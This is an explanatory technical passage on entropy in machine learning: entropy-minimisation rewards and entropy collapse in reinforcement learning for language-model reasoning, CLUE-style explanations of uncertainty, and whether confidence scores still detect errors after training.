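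*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning and reports gains on five sets of maths and science problems. Some of the maths models initially scored at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so their gains, which were the largest, probably come partly from following the required format better. Models that already followed instructions well also improved. In the paper's experiments, confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy.

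*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) minimises semantic entropy instead, which trains the model to concentrate its answers on fewer meanings. If seven of ten answers to the "kichwa" question are "head" and three are "tail", training makes "head" more likely. It would likewise reinforce the wrong answer, "tail", if seven of the ten answers were "tail".

Accuracy can still rise if the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability 0.8 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the other 30%. Sampling one answer per question gives an accuracy of 68%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 70%. Before training, the entropy was 0.50 nats on the questions it tended to get right and 0.67 on the others. Afterwards it is zero on all of them, so entropy can no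 longer be used to predict which answers are wrong.

### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, researchers usually want to keep entropy from falling, because a model that always tries the same approach cannot discover a better one. *R^3* (2026) cites work showing that entropy tends to collapse early, after which progress stalls, and that a small share of high-entropy "forking tokens" disproportionately influences how varied the reasoning is.

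The loss of variety can be measured by Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts has a Pass@32 of 97%. If training makes it repeat its most common wrong answer every time, Pass@32 falls to zero, although single-attempt accuracy drops by only 10 percentage points.

An entropy bonus subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss. The bonus depends only on probabilities, so it also rewards a model for giving probability to alternatives that make no sense. If a model is certain of the next token and moves 1% of the probability to one plausible alternative, the entropy rises to 0.056 nats. If it spreads that 1% evenly over 50,000 irrelevant tokens, the entropy rises to 0.164 nats, so the bonus is almost three times as large.

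*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient does not prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites work finding that sampling at a higher temperature only delays collapse, and adds that putting more weight on high-entropy tokens can make the entropy harder to control. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues against treating all token positions alike, and combines control of individual tokens with ordering the training problems by semantic entropy.

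*UloRL* (2025) proposes that the collapse comes from continued training on tokens the model has already mastered. A token counts as mastered if it appears in a correct answer and its probability is above a high threshold. Raising the logit of the most probable token lowers the entropy, so continued training on these tokens keeps reducing it. In all three models tested, entropy gradually fell during ordinary training but rose when training skipped the mastered tokens. This agrees with the earlier finding that tokens from better-than-expected answers drive the collapse, and narrows the cause to the mastered tokens among them.

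Lowering entropy to improve reasoning is compatible with preserving it during reinforcement learning. Lowering it can help immediately by making a model rely on what it already does most often, but reinforcement learning with a correctness reward needs varied attempts to find and strengthen better ones.

### Tracing uncertainty back to the input

The chain rule also gives the derivative of entropy with respect to each input feature, such as a pixel or an applicant's age. Averaging its absolute value over a test set ranks the features by how strongly they affect the uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues developed this method. When Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues wrote *Getting a CLUE* (2020), it was the only method they knew of for interpreting uncertainty estimates.

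The entropy gradient is zero when the output is uniform, so every input feature gets an importance of zero just where the network is most uncertain. With images, the gradient can also identify a weakness of the network rather than the part of the image that makes it ambiguous. When Antorán and colleagues changed an ambiguous digit in the direction that lowers entropy fastest, the network became confident, but the result looked like noise.

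Their alternative, CLUE, looks for a similar but realistic input about which the network is certain. It uses a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that made the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST. If $g(z)$ is the input rebuilt from a short vector $z$ and $x_0$ is the original, CLUE minimises

$$H\big(y \mid g(z)\big) + \lambda \lVert g(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$$

The second term adds up the absolute changes to the features, which favours changing only a few. The algorithm runs as follows:

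1. Encode the original input to get a starting value for $z$.
2. Rebuild an input from $z$, pass it through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder, and adjust $z$.
4. Repeat for up to 35 steps, then show the difference between the original and the final input.

For an ambiguous digit, the result may be the same digit with its lower part completed. The search stays close to realistic inputs because the decoder has learned to produce them.

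To test whether such changes remove real uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues needed data with known label probabilities. They trained a generator on a real dataset and treated it as the truth. They drew artificial data from it, trained a Bayesian classifier and the autoencoder on them, and produced explanations for the most uncertain fifth of new examples. They measured the reduction in noise by how far the true uncertainty fell, and the reduction in missing knowledge by how far the classifier's error fell. An explanation that only exploits a weakness of the classifier would reduce neither the true uncertainty nor the error.

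The comparison included one step along the input gradient, and a masking method that replaces selected features with plausible values. The scores combine the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Data (features) | Noise: gradient | CLUE | Masking | Knowledge: gradient | CLUE | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (4) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
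| Reoffending (7) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Wine quality (11) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Credit (23) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| MNIST (784) | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

CLUE was clearly best on images, but it won four of the ten comparisons overall, as many as masking. A second comparison scored how realistic the changed inputs were. According to the paper's text, CLUE was best in eight of ten tasks, but the published figures show six wins and a tie.

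The user study is more favourable to CLUE. Participants saw one uncertain and one certain example and had to predict whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain example, 62% when it was chosen at random or by other people, and 53% when it came from the gradient. Each version had only ten participants, all machine-learning graduate students.

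The explanation also depends on the autoencoder. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak autoencoder lowers the entropy just by rebuilding the input, because it smooths away unusual details. The highlighted changes then reflect what the autoencoder cannot reproduce rather than what made the classifier uncertain. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds that CLUE is slow and has no systematic way to produce varied explanations, and develops versions that address both problems.

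### Does entropy still reveal errors afterwards?

A network can lower its entropy without learning anything, by lengthening its last-layer vectors. This does less damage to entropy as a measure of uncertainty if all the vectors grow by the same factor. For example, two inputs with two-class logit gaps of 1 and 2 have entropies of 0.58 and 0.37 nats. If both gaps become five times as large, the entropies fall to 0.04 and 0.0005 nats, but the first input is still the more uncertain one. Calibration is worse, but dividing the logits by 5 would restore it. If only the first gap grows, from 1 to 5, the order reverses, and dividing all the logits by a single temperature cannot correct it.

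One remedy is to fix the length of the logit vector during training, so that the network cannot reduce its loss by making the vector longer. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that this makes the features vary along fewer dimensions, so they contain less of the information that could distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

Accuracy cannot show whether the ranking has survived. That requires measuring how well the score separates right from wrong predictions before and after training. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, did this for outlier exposure, with maximum probability as the score. The AUROC for detecting errors on familiar classes, in per cent, was:

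| Network | CIFAR-10: before | After | CIFAR-100: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 84.9 | 83.8 |
| Wide ResNet | 93.1 | 93.1 | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| DenseNet | 93.1 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 84.3 |

Two of the CIFAR-10 differences are within the variation between runs, but all three CIFAR-100 networks lost between 1 and 2 points. The loss is larger at a strict threshold. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 30% of the errors before outlier exposure and 39% after it.

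Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to lower confidence on correct predictions. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so lower confidence alone would not reduce it; confidence on correct predictions must have fallen relative to confidence on wrong ones. Their second explanation, which accounts for this better, is that outlier exposure packs each class's features more tightly and so erases differences between easy and hard examples. Their own method assigns outliers to an extra class and blends them with training images, and they report that it better detects both errors and foreign images.

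Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved calibration. For CIFAR-10, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points. But half of their test images were foreign, and they counted every prediction on those as wrong. So the same training can make confidence more useful for detecting foreign images but less useful for detecting mistakes on familiar ones.

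The evidence is less direct for training that lowers entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that a more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration. The model may have become too confident everywhere, which temperature scaling could largely correct, or its entropy may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error alone cannot distinguish these cases. A direct test would compare entropy's AUROC for predicting errors on the same questions before and after training. It would also have to account for the trained model making different errors, since training may remove the uncertain mistakes that entropy detects most easily and leave the confident ones.
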